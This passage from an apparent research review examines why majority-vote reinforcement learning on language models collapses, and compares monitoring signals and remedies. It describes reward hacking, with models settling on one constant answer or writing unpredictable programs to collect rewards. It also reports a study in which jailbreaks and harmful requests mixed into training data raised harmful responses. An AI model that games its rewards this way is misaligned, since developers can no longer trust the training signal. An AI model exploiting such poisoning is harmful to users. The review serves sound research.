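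Such recoveries appear to be rare. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models with majority votes on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They counted a question as decided when one option reached 95% probability. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another option.

The most common answer at the start doesn't always win, though. When two answers are close, luck in the first few votes can put the runner-up ahead. For the simplest case, in which each answer has its own parameter, Hwang and colleagues derive an approximation for small steps:

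chance that the runner-up wins ≈ P(Z > gap / (s × √η))

Z is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, s measures the noise in the votes, and η is the size of each training step. In one simulated example, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. Making the steps a quarter as large would lower that to about 15%. Smaller steps make the initial favourite more likely to win, which helps only if it is correct. In a real network, updates to the other answers also shift the odds, so the full method includes a correction for them.

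In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the distinct final answers in each batch of problems. The count dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until whole batches shared one answer. This count could be a useful alarm because it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Agreement among answers to the same problem is less informative, since it also rises when training goes well. Variety in the wording can be misleading too. In the collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues examined, the text was almost random although the final answers were identical.

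Another experiment points to wrong labels as the main cause. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of majority labels fell steadily before the model's accuracy dropped sharply. When the researchers removed the wrong labels from training, performance stayed stable. This shows that collapse needs wrong labels, but it doesn't show what produces them. Removing wrong labels also removes nearly all the reward for giving the same answer to every problem, and it requires knowing the correct answers.

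### Using collapse to compare models

He et al. suggest predicting how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR from how long the model takes to collapse. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the first step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the rewards that grading against the correct answers would give. By then, almost every rollout is wrong but still earns a reward, so the measure marks the end of a collapse more than its beginning.

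Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from training on correct answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three of the models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between these two groups, and seven models are too few to show how well the collapse step ranks similar models.

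He et al. say that the test needs no correct answers and uses 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. But they define it by comparing the rewards with correct answers, so a version without correct answers would need a substitute, such as the number of distinct answers. The token estimate is also based on batches of 32 problems. With their default of 64, the test would use about 2.8 times fewer tokens than full training.

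### When the model also writes the problems

In self-play, a model both writes and solves problems. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write short Python programs and predict their output. They rewarded predictions either for agreeing with the other 15 rollouts in the group or for matching the program's real output. They also rewarded the model for writing programs whose output it then failed to predict. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

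The team repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid program returns one whole number. The ranges in the table cover different ways of rewarding problem-writing.

| Reward for predictions | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
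| Real output | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Agreement worked almost as well as checking the real output when the filter was on. Without the filter, the agreement reward on Python approached its maximum within about 200 steps while accuracy fell to almost zero.

Checking the real output did not prevent collapse in the unfiltered Python runs either. The model could earn rewards by writing programs whose output was unpredictable, for example because it depended on the order in which Python stored the items of a set. No reward can teach a model to predict such output. The artificial language doesn't allow these programs, and the runs that checked real outputs in that language stayed near their starting accuracy. The agreement runs still collapsed, so unpredictable programs can't fully explain why those runs failed.

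Without the filter, an agreement-trained model unexpectedly collapsed sooner when the reward for writing problems used real outputs instead of the outputs the model claimed. Pu and colleagues think using real outputs led to cleaner programs, for which rollouts could more easily agree on a wrong answer.

The filter had to be strict. When it let through 40% of the programs that should have failed, accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.4%. An average over several tests was still 33%, slightly above its starting level, so it would have hidden the collapse. The filter also couldn't keep the model supplied with useful new problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the programs the model wrote qualified, and learning stalled.

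Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability, but their runs lasted at most 700 steps, and the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000. The results may also vary between runs. Letting through 5% of failing programs from the start gave 66.8% accuracy, but doing so only after 150 steps of strict filtering gave 42% to 48%.

### Effects on unsafe behaviour

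Because agreement rewards strengthen existing tendencies, they might also strengthen a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues tested this in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using five small Qwen and Llama models. They trained the models with majority votes on AMC problems mixed with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then used a safety classifier to measure how often the models responded harmfully to other jailbreaks.

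Training on maths alone changed the rate of harmful responses little, except in one case, where it fell from 35% to 5%. When the training data also included jailbreaks, the rate fell in 13 of 15 combinations of model and jailbreak set and rose in one, from 82% to 94% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whichever behaviour is dominant at the start, but this doesn't fit all their results. Harmful responses were initially in the majority in three combinations, but their rate fell from 74% to zero in one of these and from 90% to 88% in another.

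The way the software counted votes probably explains this. It used the end of each response as the answer, and refusals tend to end in the same words while harmful responses end in many different ways. If a quarter of the rollouts are refusals with the same ending and the rest all end differently, refusal wins the vote. The reward therefore favours the most uniform behaviour, which may not be the most common one.

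An attacker could also exploit this. Khattar and colleagues put a harmful request and a maths question in the same prompt, and training on these prompts made harmful responses more common, even in a model that had usually refused. Adding ordinary instructions to the training data also increased harmful responses in the three models they tested.

In all 15 combinations, the models gained less in maths than from training on AMC alone. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 14% on AMC without jailbreaks and between 0% and 9% with them. Some models began to reuse stock sentences. One often called a question a classic problem and answered 0, even when that was wrong.

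### How well the remedies work

Stopping early is simple and effective if a developer has correct answers for some problems. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other tests was also close to its best. But stopping early only preserves the gains made so far. A developer without correct answers could instead watch the number of distinct answers, or the flip rate that Lin and colleagues use.

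Fixing the labels in advance removes most of the reward for a constant answer. If the labels come from the original model's votes, a model that answers "1" to everything is rewarded only on problems whose label is 1. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels kept training stable and worked about as well as labels updated at every step. However, the original model's mistakes stay in the training data.

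A KL penalty did much less. He et al. found that β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The formula for the ideal update helps explain why. At that β, the reward can multiply the odds of the majority answer by e²⁰⁰, so the penalty barely limits how dominant that answer can become. A much larger β would limit this dominance, but it would also restrict what the model could learn from a correct label.

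Outside verification is the only one of these remedies that adds new information about correctness. He et al. tested a weaker form of it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. The share of correct verdicts dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, then recovered to above 50%. Accuracy kept rising, and an instruction-tuned version of the model went from just over 60% to more than 80%. However, Countdown is a favourable case because a simple program could check every solution exactly.

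### Whether better engineering can prevent collapse

He and colleagues argue that the starting model determines when collapse happens, and that tuning can only delay it. Their main evidence is a search across five rewards and four kinds of setting, which found none that kept improving the model. The lock-in that Hwang and colleagues observed supports this argument, because once a model settles on a wrong answer, the vote gives it no signal to correct it. But the search mostly adjusted existing rewards on one small model, so it can't rule out a better method.

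Ye and colleagues propose one such method, OM-GRPO. It rewards each rollout by its answer's share of the votes but doesn't train on the tokens of the final answer, so the model can't simply learn to write a popular answer. It also shows the model pairs of its own solutions, has it answer again, and counts those answers in the vote. Training stayed stable on all three models they tested, including the Qwen3-1.7B-Base that He and colleagues used. That model averaged 35.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 32.6% for majority voting at its best checkpoint and 35.6% for training on correct answers. A model could still exploit the reward by learning reasoning that always leads to the same answer.

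*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results for engineering. It treats every answer among the rollouts as a possible label and gives more weight to common ones. When there are only two answers, the advantages under one label are the opposite of those under the other, so the combined update is the ordinary majority update multiplied by the difference between the two weights. If the weights equal the vote shares, a 70–30 split gives an update 40% as large as usual, and a 51–49 split gives one 2% as large. RESTRAIN uses a different curve to set the weights, but closer votes still produce smaller updates.

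The method also penalizes all 16 rollouts if no answer appears at least three times, and it gives less weight to problems on which the original model's answers varied widely. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems and tested it on four maths and two science benchmarks.

| Training method | Average of all six | Average of the four maths benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.0% | 34.3% |
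| Majority labels, updated at every step | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| Majority labels, easy problems only | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| Majority labels, fixed in advance | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Correct answers | 51.4% | 49.0% |

Training with ordinary majority voting collapsed after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN remained stable. RESTRAIN nearly matched training with correct answers overall because it scored higher on the science tests. In maths it was 2.9 points behind, although still well ahead of the other methods that didn't use correct answers. On a second model, derived from Llama, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for majority voting and 39.6% for training with correct answers.

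Removing the label weighting brought the collapse back and lowered the six-benchmark average to 37.5%, which is good evidence that the weighting had prevented the collapse. But the method is sensitive to its settings. Doubling the penalty for divided votes, or applying it whenever no answer appeared at least five times, sharply reduced accuracy. A developer without correct answers to test against might struggle to choose these settings.

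Both methods can avoid collapse within a few hundred steps, even on a model and a dataset where ordinary voting fails. But neither rewards giving the same answer to every problem less than answering correctly. If every rollout gave that same answer, the vote in either method would provide no signal to change it, so training stays stable only if the model never reaches that point.
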